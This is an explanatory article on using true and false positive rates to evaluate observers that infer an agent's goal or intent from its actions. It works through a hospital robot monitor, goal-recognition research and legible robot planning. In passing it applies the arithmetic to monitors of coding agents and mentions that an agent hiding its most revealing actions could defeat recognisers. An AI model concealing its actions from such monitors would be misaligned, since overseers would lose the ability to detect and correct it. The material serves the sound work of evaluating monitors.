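# Using true and false positive rates to measure how well intent and safe behaviour are recognised from actions

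## What is being measured, and how the rates are calculated

True and false positive rates measure how well an observer answers a yes-or-no question. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the observer identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of all other cases that the observer mistakes for real ones. Hospitals use these rates to judge screening tests, and email providers use them to judge spam filters. They also work for questions about behaviour, such as whether a driver is about to change lanes or whether a program's deletion of a file was intended.

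The observed agent can be a person, a robot or a program. Its planner is the part that chooses actions to reach a goal. The observer, which may also be a person or a program, sees the actions and infers something about the agent. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, treat this inference as a function that takes part of the agent's history and returns a prediction about some property of the agent, such as its next action, its general style (for example, "aggressive") or its goal.

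Suppose a hospital delivery robot leaves the loading bay and travels down a long corridor to either a supply room, which it is allowed to enter, or a drug store, which it is not. A monitoring program follows the robot on camera and must decide before the robot arrives whether to alert a guard.

### Goal, constraint and intent

Working out where the robot is going means identifying its goal, a task called goal recognition in automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to work out sequences of actions. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines the task by a description of the world and the actions possible in it, a list of candidate goals, and a sequence of observations. Exactly one candidate is correct, and the observer does not know which. The robot has two candidate goals, one for each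 room, so an observer restricted to that list cannot conclude that the robot is looking for a charging point.

A constraint is a state or action that the agent must avoid on the way to its goal. Suppose the robot reaches the supply room by a long loop that keeps it away from the corridor outside the drug store. An observer who already knows the destination can guess that the corridor is off limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that automate this guess. A program computes the best route without any constraint, compares it with the route the agent took, marks the area that only the computed route crosses as forbidden, and repeats until the two routes agree. But different combinations of goal and constraint can explain the same behaviour. If the robot had a parcel to drop off along the loop, the detour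 would not be evidence of a constraint. These methods therefore usually assume that the observer knows the agent's goal.

Intent concerns the results of an action. Suppose the robot does enter the drug store and crushes a box of vials under its wheels. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intended a result. The agent intended it if guaranteeing the same result under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the match, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. By the same reasoning, the robot did not intend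 to break the vials if its planner would still have sent it into the drug store had the vials been certain to break anyway.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, reviews mainly English and American criminal law and separates direct intent, where the result is the person's aim, from oblique intent, where the person knows that the result is a virtually certain side effect. Someone who bombs an aircraft to collect on the insurance obliquely intends the deaths of the passengers, and in England that can be enough for murder. Ward and colleagues set out to capture only direct intent. Bob knew that the car would burn, so a labeller who counts oblique intent would probably mark its destruction as intended. Recklessness, the conscious taking of an unreasonable risk, ranks below intent in law. Intent does not depend on success, so an assassin who fires from so far away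 that a hit is unlikely still intends to kill.

Harmful acts and harmful intent need separate labels. A robot whose outdated map shows the drug store as the supply room commits a harmful act without intending to. If a robot sets out to raid the drug store but finds the door locked and turns back, it has harmful intent but commits no harmful act. If each trip gets only one "harmful" label, the labeller has to choose whether it refers to the act or the intent, and that choice affects every error rate calculated from the labels.

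### The table of outcomes

From here on, the hospital's observer judges only whether the robot is heading for the drug store. "Yes" is the positive class, the result the test is meant to detect, and "positive" doesn't imply approval. Each answer is scored against the ground truth, which is the destination in the planner's log.

Suppose the observer watches 1,000 trips, 100 of them bound for the drug store. The counts below come from an invented example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026); the original example does not involve a robot.

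| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for the drug store | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Bound for the supply room | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Every rate divides one cell by a row total or a column total.

| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), also recall or sensitivity | Share of drug-store trips that the observer flags | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
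| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of drug-store trips that the observer misses | 20 / 100 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of supply-room trips that the observer wrongly flags | 90 / 900 | 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 80 / 170 | 0.47 |
| False discovery rate | Share of alarms that are wrong | 90 / 170 | 0.53 |

TPR and FNR always add up to 1, and so do precision and the false discovery rate. The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 90 false alarms. The false positive rate divides them by all legitimate deliveries, so staff waiting for supplies find that one legitimate delivery in ten sets off an alarm. The false discovery rate divides them by all alarms, so the guard, who sees only the alarms, finds that more than half are false.

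Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor substitute for these rates. The observer's accuracy is 890 out of 1,000, or 0.89, while a broken camera that never raised an alarm would score 0.90 despite having a true positive rate of 0.

### Moving the threshold

Most observers do not produce a bare yes or no. They compute a score, such as an estimated probability that the robot is bound for the drug store, and raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases and also triggers more false alarms. Baygin and colleagues applied five thresholds to one set of 2,000 synthetic cases, 200 of them positive, with these results:

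| Threshold | Missed positives | False alarms | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.568 | 44 | 67 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 0.500 | 36 | 108 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.415 | 22 | 176 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.353 | 16 | 239 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.280 | 10 | 348 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Going from the top row to the bottom row prevents 34 misses but adds 281 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if one miss does more damage than about eight false alarms. Baygin and colleagues counted one miss as equal to twenty false alarms, and with that weighting the threshold of 0.280 had the lowest total error of the five. The highest total was at 0.568, which they had picked because it maximised F1, a popular score that combines precision and TPR but does not account for how much damage each kind of error does.

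A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that no alarm sounds, to the top right, where it is so low that every trip sets off the alarm. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners, and a good observer's curve bows towards the top left. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

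A single pair of rates is one point on such a curve. A second observer with both a higher TPR and a higher FPR than the first may be no better at telling the trips apart, because its designers may just have set a lower threshold. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, Pollanen (2026) proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the available pairs of rates unchanged.

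Some observers can also abstain, or decline to answer, when the evidence is too weak. The two-by-two table has no cell for abstentions, so the scorer has to state whether an abstention on a real positive counts as a miss.

### Rare positives

TPR and FPR each use a single row of the outcome table, so adding more trips of one kind does not in itself change them. Precision mixes the two rows, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are really positive. Write *b* for the base rate. True alarms then make up a share *b* × TPR of all trips, and false alarms make up (1 − *b*) × FPR, which gives

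Precision = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR).

With the robot's figures, precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 0.47, as before. Suppose instead that only one trip in a hundred is bound for the drug store, and the observer is the same. In 10,000 trips there are 100 real cases. The observer catches 80 of them and raises 990 false alarms on the other 9,900 trips. Precision drops to 80 / 1,070, or about 0.07, and the guard answers about twelve false alarms for every real one.

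Pollanen rearranges the formula to find how good an observer would have to be. Precision reaches one half only when TPR divided by FPR is at least (1 − *b*) / *b*, which is 99 for a base rate of 1%. The robot's observer has a ratio of 8. To reach 99 with its TPR still at 0.80, it would have to cut its FPR from 0.10 to about 0.008. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor in real use, including one that screens a coding agent's commands.

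A ROC curve does not show how the base rate affects precision. Baygin and colleagues took a balanced set of scores and copied every negative case until positives made up 1% of the total. The area under the curve stayed at 0.866, while average precision, a summary of precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. They also warn that when the base rate changes in real data, the cases themselves tend to change too, and TPR and FPR may change with them.

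Rare positives also leave little data for estimating the TPR. The robot's 0.80 is based on 100 trips, not 1,000, and another 100 would have given a slightly different figure by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For 80 catches out of 100, the range is 0.71 to 0.87. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a TPR of 0.88. With 300 real positives the interval is 0.838 to 0.912, and with 30 it is 0.719 to 0.955. An observer who scores 0.88 on 30 dangerous cases might therefore have a true miss rate anywhere from about one in twenty to more than one in four. These intervals use Wilson's method, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half. The simplest textbook formula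 gives 0.763 to 0.996 for the same 30 cases, and it is unreliable when samples are small and rates are close to 0 or 1. Both *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) favour Wilson's method over the textbook formula for small yes-or-no tests of AI systems.

### Reading a reported rate

To interpret a TPR of 0.80, the reader needs to know four things, one of which is which class counts as positive. If "bound for the supply room" were the positive class, the same 1,000 decisions would give a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20. The dangerous mistakes would then be the false positives, as they are in any test that treats "aligned" as the positive class.

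The rates also depend on whether an evaluator counts trips, seconds of video or whole robots. In an example that Baygin and colleagues constructed, 700 recordings came from ten people. The classifier was right on 86% of the recordings, but its average accuracy per person was only 69%, because three people with many recordings dominated the total. Treating the recordings as independent also gave a misleadingly narrow confidence interval of 0.83 to 0.88, which widened to 0.68 to 0.92 when they accounted for the similarity between recordings of the same person.

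A planner's log can establish where a robot was going, but for many other questions the ground truth is a human judgement. Anglin points out that even experts can reasonably disagree, in which case a researcher may prefer to report agreement between two judges without treating either as correct. The choice of label can change the rates considerably. Suppose that 40 of the 100 drug-store trips happened because of an outdated map, and that the observer flagged 30 of those. If the ground truth is changed to "intended to enter a forbidden room", those 30 alarms become false positives. With the same decisions from the observer, precision falls from 0.47 to 0.29.

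Finally, a score can be attributable to the observer, the planner or the pair. Even a mediocre observer will catch the robot if it veers towards the drug store as soon as it leaves the loading bay, but an excellent one may fail if both routes share the corridor until the last few metres. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Explicability?* that how readable a plan is depends on the observer's model of the agent as well as on the agent's own model. In a small demonstration, Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five different plans for the same goal, a particular stack of lettered blocks, and hid half of the actions in each. An established goal recogniser identified the goal from only one of the five. An evaluator needs to test an observer on behaviour from many planners before crediting a score to the observer, and to show a planner's behaviour to many observers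 before crediting a score to the planner.

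## Recognising a planner's goal from part of its action sequence

The hospital observer answered a yes-or-no question about two rooms. In most goal recognition research, the observer has a longer list of candidate goals and an incomplete record of the agent's actions. The observer can return one goal, several tied goals or, in some systems, none, and the true and false positive rates depend on how the scorer treats each kind of answer.

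### Fitting a plan to each candidate goal

Older systems compared the agent's actions with a library of known plans. Albrecht and Stone note that such libraries can be tedious to write and may be incomplete. Goal recognition as planning needs only a domain model, which lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires and its effects. The observer runs a planner on this model to work out how an agent would behave if it had each candidate goal.

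Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, kept every goal for which some optimal plan, meaning one with the lowest possible cost, fitted the observed actions. A single wasted step could therefore rule out the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this all-or-nothing test with a probability for each goal. They run a planner twice per goal, once to find the lowest-cost plan that complies with the observations and once to find the lowest-cost plan that does not. If the complying plan has a lower cost than the other, or one only slightly higher, the observed actions are good evidence for that goal.

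Write Δ for the cost of the complying plan minus the cost of the other one. For an agent with the goal in question, the odds of acting as observed rather than otherwise are then e^(−βΔ) to 1. The number β expresses how strictly the observer expects the agent to minimise costs. According to *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020), researchers tune it to how optimal they judge the agent to be. Bayes' rule combines the resulting likelihood with a prior, the probability of the goal before any observation:

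P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across the list. These are the posteriors.

Suppose the hospital robot turns into a side passage. The minimum cost of reaching the supply room is 10 units through the passage and 12 without it, so Δ is −2. For the drug store, the minimum costs are 14 and 10, so Δ is 4. With β set to 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.02, and equal priors give the supply room a posterior of 0.98. With β set to 0.25, for an agent that often wanders, the same turn gives a posterior of only 0.70.

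### Goals with a time order

Ramírez and Geffner assumed that every action has a predictable effect. Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, dropped that assumption and also allowed goals whose parts must be achieved in a particular order. In one of their domains, a household robot may want to wipe a desk and then put a book on it, or put the book down and then wipe the desk. An observer that considers only which facts the robot wants to make true cannot tell these goals apart.

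An action can have several outcomes, so the planner produces a policy that covers them instead of one fixed sequence of actions. The observer computes one policy for each candidate goal and lists the ways each policy could play out, leaving out repeated loops. It then scores the goals as follows.

1. For each action in a policy, it calculates the average number of steps that remain to the goal.
2. For each observed action, it divides a goal's average by the total for all the candidates. A low share counts in favour of the goal.
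3. If an observed action never occurs under a goal's policy, the observer sets the distance to about 148 (e⁵). If two successive observations never occur in that order, it also multiplies the score by about 2.7 (e).
4. It averages the scores over all the observed actions. Calling this average E, the likelihood is 1 / (1 + E), and Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into posteriors.

The answer is the goal with the highest posterior, or all such goals if there is a tie.

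Pereira and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that drives between numbered locations and may get a flat tyre on the way. The car starts at location 11. The candidate goals are locations 51, 33 and 15, and the true goal is 33. The observer sees only two actions, a move from 11 to 21 and a tyre change at 22. The tyre change nearly rules out location 51, because the route there does not pass through 22. The routes to 33 and 15 are the same as far as location 23. The method ranks location 33 above location 15 only because it is nearer, with an average of 2.5 steps left after the tyre change, compared with 4 for location 15.

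The published posteriors are 0.524 for location 33, 0.475 for location 15 and 0.001 for location 51. The arithmetic is slightly inconsistent, since the likelihoods printed in the paper give about 0.51, 0.47 and 0.02, and the formula as written gives 0.41, 0.39 and 0.19. All three sets of figures rank the locations in the same order.

The observer returns location 33, and the scorer records one true positive and two true negatives. The score would have been the same with a posterior of 0.999. If the car had been heading to location 15, the same two actions would have produced the same posteriors, and the scorer would have recorded a false negative and a false positive.

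Picking only the most probable goal therefore discards the probability of the runner-up, which may be the goal that matters most. If location 15 were the drug store, a guard who wanted a warning whenever the risk exceeded 0.1 would not get one, even though the probability of that goal was 0.475. A separate threshold of 0.1 for the drug store would trigger the warning.

### Results in six domains

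Pereira and colleagues tested the method in six domains: stacking blocks, delivering packages, tidying a house, air travel and two versions of the tyre world. They built six datasets, one for each kind of goal, with about 390 problems each. Many candidate lists contained nearly identical goals, such as the same two facts in opposite orders. The observer saw 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the agent's actions. In each problem, the true goal counted as the positive and every other candidate as a negative.

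The table gives TPR and then FPR, averaged over the six domains.

| Kind of goal | Average number of candidates | 10% seen | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together, no order | 5.2 | 0.75 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.08 | 0.83 / 0.09 | 0.86 / 0.08 | 0.85 / 0.09 |
| Eventually A | 5.2 | 0.74 / 0.11 | 0.86 / 0.10 | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.95 / 0.09 |
| A before B (ordering) | 4.0 | 0.68 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.13 | 0.88 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.05 |
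| A until B | 4.0 | 0.79 / 0.11 | 0.91 / 0.12 | 0.93 / 0.10 | 0.97 / 0.09 | 0.97 / 0.07 |
| A now, B at some earlier time | 4.0 | 0.73 / 0.11 | 0.84 / 0.07 | 0.89 / 0.08 | 0.95 / 0.07 | 0.97 / 0.07 |
| A now, no B since C | 4.0 | 0.76 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.09 | 0.97 / 0.07 | 0.94 / 0.02 |

For ordering goals at the 10% level, the observer saw an average of 2.1 actions. A TPR of 0.68 from so little evidence is well above the 0.25 expected from random guessing among four candidates. The FPR was only 0.15, but each problem has three wrong goals, so the observer returned about 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 wrong goals per problem, along with 0.68 correct ones. Precision was therefore about 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.45), or 0.60, meaning that roughly two in five of the returned goals were wrong. As a check, these figures imply an F1 of 0.64, close to the 0.62 that Pereira and colleagues report.

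The averages also hide large differences between domains. When the goal was to achieve two facts in any order, the observer found it every time in the simpler tyre world from 10% of the actions. In the tidying domain, its TPR was 0.37 with 10% of the actions and 0.33 with all of them, so missing evidence cannot explain the errors it made with the full sequence.

At "10% seen", the observer receives a tenth of the plan's actions, in order but with gaps, as if a sensor had missed the rest. These are not necessarily the first tenth, and may include late actions that give the goal away. The TPR at 10% is therefore a poor guide to how early an observer would recognise a goal. In a separate test, the observer saw the actions one at a time, and the score was the percentage of steps at which the true goal ranked first. In an example with ten actions and five candidate goals, the true goal ranked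 first after the fourth action, lost the lead at the fifth, then regained it at the sixth and kept it, for a score of 60%. Average scores across the datasets were above 58%. Recognising a goal only in the second half of a plan may be of little use to someone who has to step in early.

The test conditions favoured the observer. Its policies came from PRP, one of the planners that generated the agent's behaviour. Pereira and colleagues also assume that the observer knows which actions the agent prefers. None of the observations were false, and the agent was unaware of the observer, so it did not try to reveal or hide its goal.

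### Ties and spread

An observer that always returned exactly one goal would return one wrong goal for every miss. For ordering goals at the 10% level, that would be 0.32 wrong goals per problem. The actual figure was about 0.45, so the observer must sometimes have returned more than one goal.

The spread is the average number of goals returned. Its minimum in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) is 1, which means the observer always returns a single goal. Here the spread is 0.68 + 0.45, or about 1.13. Comparing this observer with deliberately bad ones, each choosing from four candidate goals, shows why no single rate is enough.

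| Observer | TPR | FPR | Spread | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns all four goals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Picks one goal at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always picks one wrong goal | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Pereira and colleagues, ordering goals, 10% seen | 0.68 | 0.15 | 1.13 | 0.60 |

Returning every goal gives a perfect TPR because the true goal is always among those returned, but the user learns nothing that was not already in the candidate list.

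An observer that always picks one wrong goal has an FPR of about 0.33 when there are four candidates and about 0.05 (1/19) when there are twenty. Because longer lists make a low FPR easier to achieve, FPRs from tests with different numbers of candidates are not comparable. The number of wrong goals picked per problem is easier to interpret.

If two goals fit the evidence equally well, returning both is more accurate than picking one at random, and may be all a user needs if both goals call for the same response. But it is misleading to credit the observer with finding the true goal without mentioning the other goals it returned.

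### A true positive rate of 100%

*Behaviour Recognition with Kinodynamic Planning Over Continuous Domains* shows how much difference ties can make. The study simulated two drones. The red one flew straight, and the blue one performed one of five manoeuvres:

- flying straight
- pure pursuit, which means heading directly for the red drone
- lead pursuit, which means aiming 30 degrees ahead of it
- offensive flight, which means keeping it in front
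- stern conversion, which means getting behind it

The 720 scenarios covered 36 starting positions and four relative orientations. The observer planned a path for each manoeuvre and ranked the manoeuvres by how close their paths were to the one it had seen.

The study defines the TPR as the share of time steps at which the correct manoeuvre ranks first or ties for first. The observer's TPR was 100%. The introduction gives a false negative rate of 2%, but under the usual definitions the two rates must add up to 100%. The results and conclusion give a false negative rate of 0%, so the 2% is probably a mistake.

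A second measure, the "single true positive rate", counts only the time steps at which the correct manoeuvre ranks first alone. The observer could single out the correct manoeuvre in 434 of the 720 scenarios, or 60%. In the other 286, at least one wrong manoeuvre tied with the right one. Among the 434, when offensive flight was the correct manoeuvre, it ranked first alone for 86.5% of the time on average, and for 49.5% in the worst scenario.

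The observer singled out the correct manoeuvre in 76% of scenarios when the drones approached each other head-on, but in 37% when they started facing away from each other, because every manoeuvre except flying straight then begins with a similar large turn. Flying straight never tied with another manoeuvre.

The perfect TPR is also less surprising than it looks, because the observations had no noise and planners had generated both the blue drone's flight and the paths that the observer compared with it. The correct manoeuvre was almost certain to be among the best matches, so the test was whether the other manoeuvres matched just as well. According to the study, an observer that named every manoeuvre would do well on the other measures but be useless in practice, "if not outright dangerous". One suggested remedy is to group similar manoeuvres, since confusing two kinds of pursuit may matter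 much less than mistaking a pursuit for straight flight.

### When the true goal is missing from the list

In all of these tests, the true goal is on the candidate list. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses language models as observers, also requires this in its problem definition.

The posteriors add up to 1 across the list of candidate goals, so if the true goal is missing, its share goes to goals that the agent is not pursuing. In the tyre-world example, removing location 33, the true goal, and applying the published formula to the other two raises the posterior for location 15 from 0.39 to 0.66, although the observer has seen nothing new. This is higher than the 0.41 that the same formula gave location 33 when it was on the list.

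If the true goal is missing from a closed list of candidates, there is no correct goal for the observer to find, and every goal it returns is a false positive. A false positive rate measured only on problems that list the true goal does not show how often this would happen. To handle unlisted goals, an observer needs a "none of these" answer or the ability to abstain when every candidate fits badly, and the test has to include problems where the true goal is unlisted. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, name the closed list as a limitation of their own recogniser and suggest that novelty detection could help.

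### Agents with habits

Cost-based recognition also assumes that the agent is roughly efficient. It treats actions as evidence for a goal when they fit a near-optimal plan for reaching it (*Planning as Goal Recognition*, 2026).

Goal recognition can still work when a planner is occasionally inefficient. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) found that an adapted version of the planning approach was still accurate on many inefficient paths, although it took up to 30 times as long to run as the paper's own method. Consistent habits are harder to handle because their effects do not average out over more actions.

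Elhadad and colleagues describe someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the store are equally short, and this person always takes the northern one, through a park. If the person sets off east instead, an observer who knows this habit will conclude that the destination is probably work, while one who considers only route length will consider both destinations equally likely.

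GRAIL learns such habits from recordings. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy to imitate an agent pursuing that goal. It then compares the actions each policy would have taken with the observed actions, and picks the goal whose policy matches best. Elhadad and colleagues trained the policies in three ways and compared each with GRAQL, an earlier recogniser that learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error.

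In the main test of habits, an agent on a small grid went north and then east to reach one of two possible goals, and east and then south to reach the other. After seeing the first 20% to 40% of each path, all three versions of GRAIL had an F1 of 1.0, while GRAQL scored about 0.3 to 0.5, roughly what guessing would achieve. The test shows that an observer that assumes only efficiency can fail to recognise the goal of an agent with a habit. However, the test was very easy for an observer that knew the habit, because the agent's first step revealed its goal.

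GRAIL's advantage was smaller and less consistent in other tests. When the agent made pointless turns before every move, and the observer saw 30% of the path and had six candidate goals, GRAQL's F1 was 0.57 and the three versions of GRAIL scored between 0.77 and 0.84. With two candidates and only 10% of the path, GRAQL scored 0.83 and GRAIL between 0.53 and 0.80. GRAQL was also slightly ahead when the agent was efficient and there were two candidates. These scores are averages over ten tasks, and some had a wide spread, such as GRAQL's 0.83, which had a standard deviation of 0.34.

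GRAIL also needs recordings of the agent, each labelled with the goal it was pursuing. The grid experiments used seven per goal for training, and those with a simulated robot arm used 150. A delivery company could collect that many for ordinary trips, but a hospital is unlikely to have even seven recordings of its robot making forbidden trips to the drug store. The robot's habits on permitted trips may not carry over to those.

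### Missing and misread actions

Observers also make mistakes about what the agent did. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) compared three recognisers that handle such mistakes differently. The planning-based PANDA-Rec requires the observed actions to match the beginning of a possible plan exactly. Elexir-MCTS treats actions like words in a sentence and applies grammar rules of different lengths, so a gap in the observations need not prevent every match. RAGeR looks for the stored example that most resembles the observations.

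In the computer game Minecraft, the agent was trying to obtain one of several foods. In Monroe, a standard set of disaster-relief problems, it had one of ten goals, such as clearing a road. The researchers then deleted random actions or replaced the objects involved in them (their parameters) with random ones. The table gives the F1 scores.

| What the observer received | PANDA-Rec | Elexir-MCTS | RAGeR |
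|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft: the agent's own plan | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Minecraft: the actions it carried out | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Same actions, 25% missing | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Same actions, 75% missing | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Same actions, 75% of parameters replaced | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Monroe: the agent's own plan | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Same plan, 25% of actions missing | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

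PANDA-Rec scored perfectly when given the agent's plan, but lost more than a quarter of its score when given the actions the agent actually carried out. In Minecraft, an agent standing close to ripe wheat picks it up automatically, so the expected "gather" step never appears. Replaced parameters lowered the score even more, because PANDA-Rec rejects any action whose object is of the wrong type.

Missing actions hardly affected RAGeR, but its score on Monroe was low even with complete data. In Minecraft, it did slightly better when actions were missing. The study's explanation is that most actions there reveal little about the goal, so random deletion removes mainly uninformative actions and makes the informative ones stand out. The study did not test an agent that deliberately concealed its most revealing actions, which would have the opposite effect.

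The Monroe scores also show that a test's difficulty depends on more than the share of actions seen. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), two other recognisers reached 100% accuracy on Monroe after seeing the first 30% of each plan without gaps, because plans for different goals usually diverge after a few actions. PANDA-Rec and Elexir-MCTS saw about 75% of each plan, with random gaps, but their F1 scores were below 0.3.

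## Scoring a planner by whether others can read its goal

Most goal recognition research scores the observer, but researchers who build robots to work alongside people often score the planner. They choose an observer, change how the robot behaves, and credit the planner when the observer identifies the robot's true goal.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports a test with 20 people and a simulated robot that inferred where each person wanted to go. When the robot moved in the standard way, people correctly named its inferred goal in 54 of 100 trials. When it moved in a way designed to reveal that goal, they named it in 96 of 100 trials, and in 99 with a stronger version of the design. Treating the inferred goal as the positive class gives true positive rates of 0.54, 0.96 and 0.99. The same people took part in all three conditions, so the improvement came from the planner.

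### Legible and predictable movement

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines two properties of motion that are easy to confuse. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently, which means maximising P(goal | motion). Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, which means maximising P(motion | goal).

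Suppose two bottles stand 10 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 25 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them, aiming for the bottle on the right. The predictable path is a straight line, 25.5 centimetres long. The hand could also move diagonally at first, 5 centimetres right and 5 forward, and then go straight ahead to the bottle. That path is 27.1 centimetres long and would look odd to someone who knew the goal, but it shows much earlier which bottle the hand is heading for.

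Dragan and Srinivasa's model of the observer is based on costs, as Ramírez and Geffner's is. If cost is distance in centimetres and both bottles are equally likely at the start, the odds on the right-hand bottle are e^d to 1, where d is how much nearer the hand is to that bottle than to the other. Once the hand has moved 5 centimetres forward, d is 0.48 on the straight path and 2.36 on the bent one. The observer therefore gives the correct bottle a probability of 0.62 on the straight path and 0.91 on the bent one.

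The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement and gives more weight to the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, for example. The score is not a true positive rate. An observer who always named the more probable bottle would be right on both paths, giving each a TPR of 1, even though the straight path leaves much more doubt.

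Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the two definitions on videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. To measure legibility, they asked viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. A score combining speed and correctness averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant but small. Viewers found the direct path more predictable for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. In a follow-up, five people each imagined a different path for HERB. One thought its large hand would have to go round the other object to avoid knocking it over.

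The formula also doesn't account for the limits of exaggeration. In the simple two-goal case, bending the path further always raises the legibility score, but in a second experiment with 297 people, measured legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, the most exaggerated path left viewers less confident than a moderate one did, and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object. The model excludes that possibility because the two objects are its only candidate goals.

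### Transparent planning

*Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to tasks made up of separate actions, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Its planner uses a goal recogniser as a model of the observer.

1. The planner starts with the probability that the observer assigns to each candidate goal before seeing any action. In the experiments, all goals were equally likely.
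2. It searches through possible sequences of actions and uses the goal recogniser to predict how each sequence would change the observer's probabilities.
3. It scores each sequence by how close those probabilities are, on average, to certainty about the true goal.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence it has found, and then plans again.
5. It stops when the true goal is more probable than every other goal by at least 1/n, where n is the number of candidates. With two candidates, the true goal needs a probability of at least 0.75.

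In one example, a robot has to spell BASH with lettered blocks, and the observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The most efficient plan for either word begins by moving the H to the table, so that move doesn't show the observer which word is the goal. The transparent planner picks up the S instead, because that is an efficient first step only for BASH. It then builds ASH on top of the B, a stack the robot has to take apart to finish the word. If the observer still seems unconvinced, the robot may put the A back on the S to repeat the signal. MacNally and colleagues do not require the planner to make progress on its task while it communicates. An ordinary planner can take over once the observer has understood.

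They compared this planner in nine domains with LAMA, an ordinary planner that only pursues its goal. All the observers were programs. Two used Ramírez and Geffner's cost-based methods, one with the all-or-nothing test and the other with probabilities. A third looked for landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The transparent planner's internal model approximated the probabilistic cost-based observer throughout.

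The table shows how many actions the transparent planner needed to convey its goal, divided by the number LAMA needed. Values below 1 mean the transparent planner needed fewer actions.

| Domain | Cost-based observer, probabilistic | Cost-based observer, all-or-nothing | Landmark observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Grid navigation | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Blocks | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
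| Kitchen | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| Intrusion detection | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.92 |
| Mean of all nine domains | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.31 |

The transparent planner needed about a third fewer actions on average with the cost-based observers, but about a third more with the landmark observer. In intrusion detection, it was quicker than LAMA in 19 of 23 problems with the probabilistic observer and never slower. With the landmark observer, it was quicker in 3 and slower in 17. Its repeated signals, such as stacking and unstacking the A, delayed the landmark actions that this observer relies on. MacNally and colleagues acknowledge that their planner is "overfitting" cost-based recognisers.

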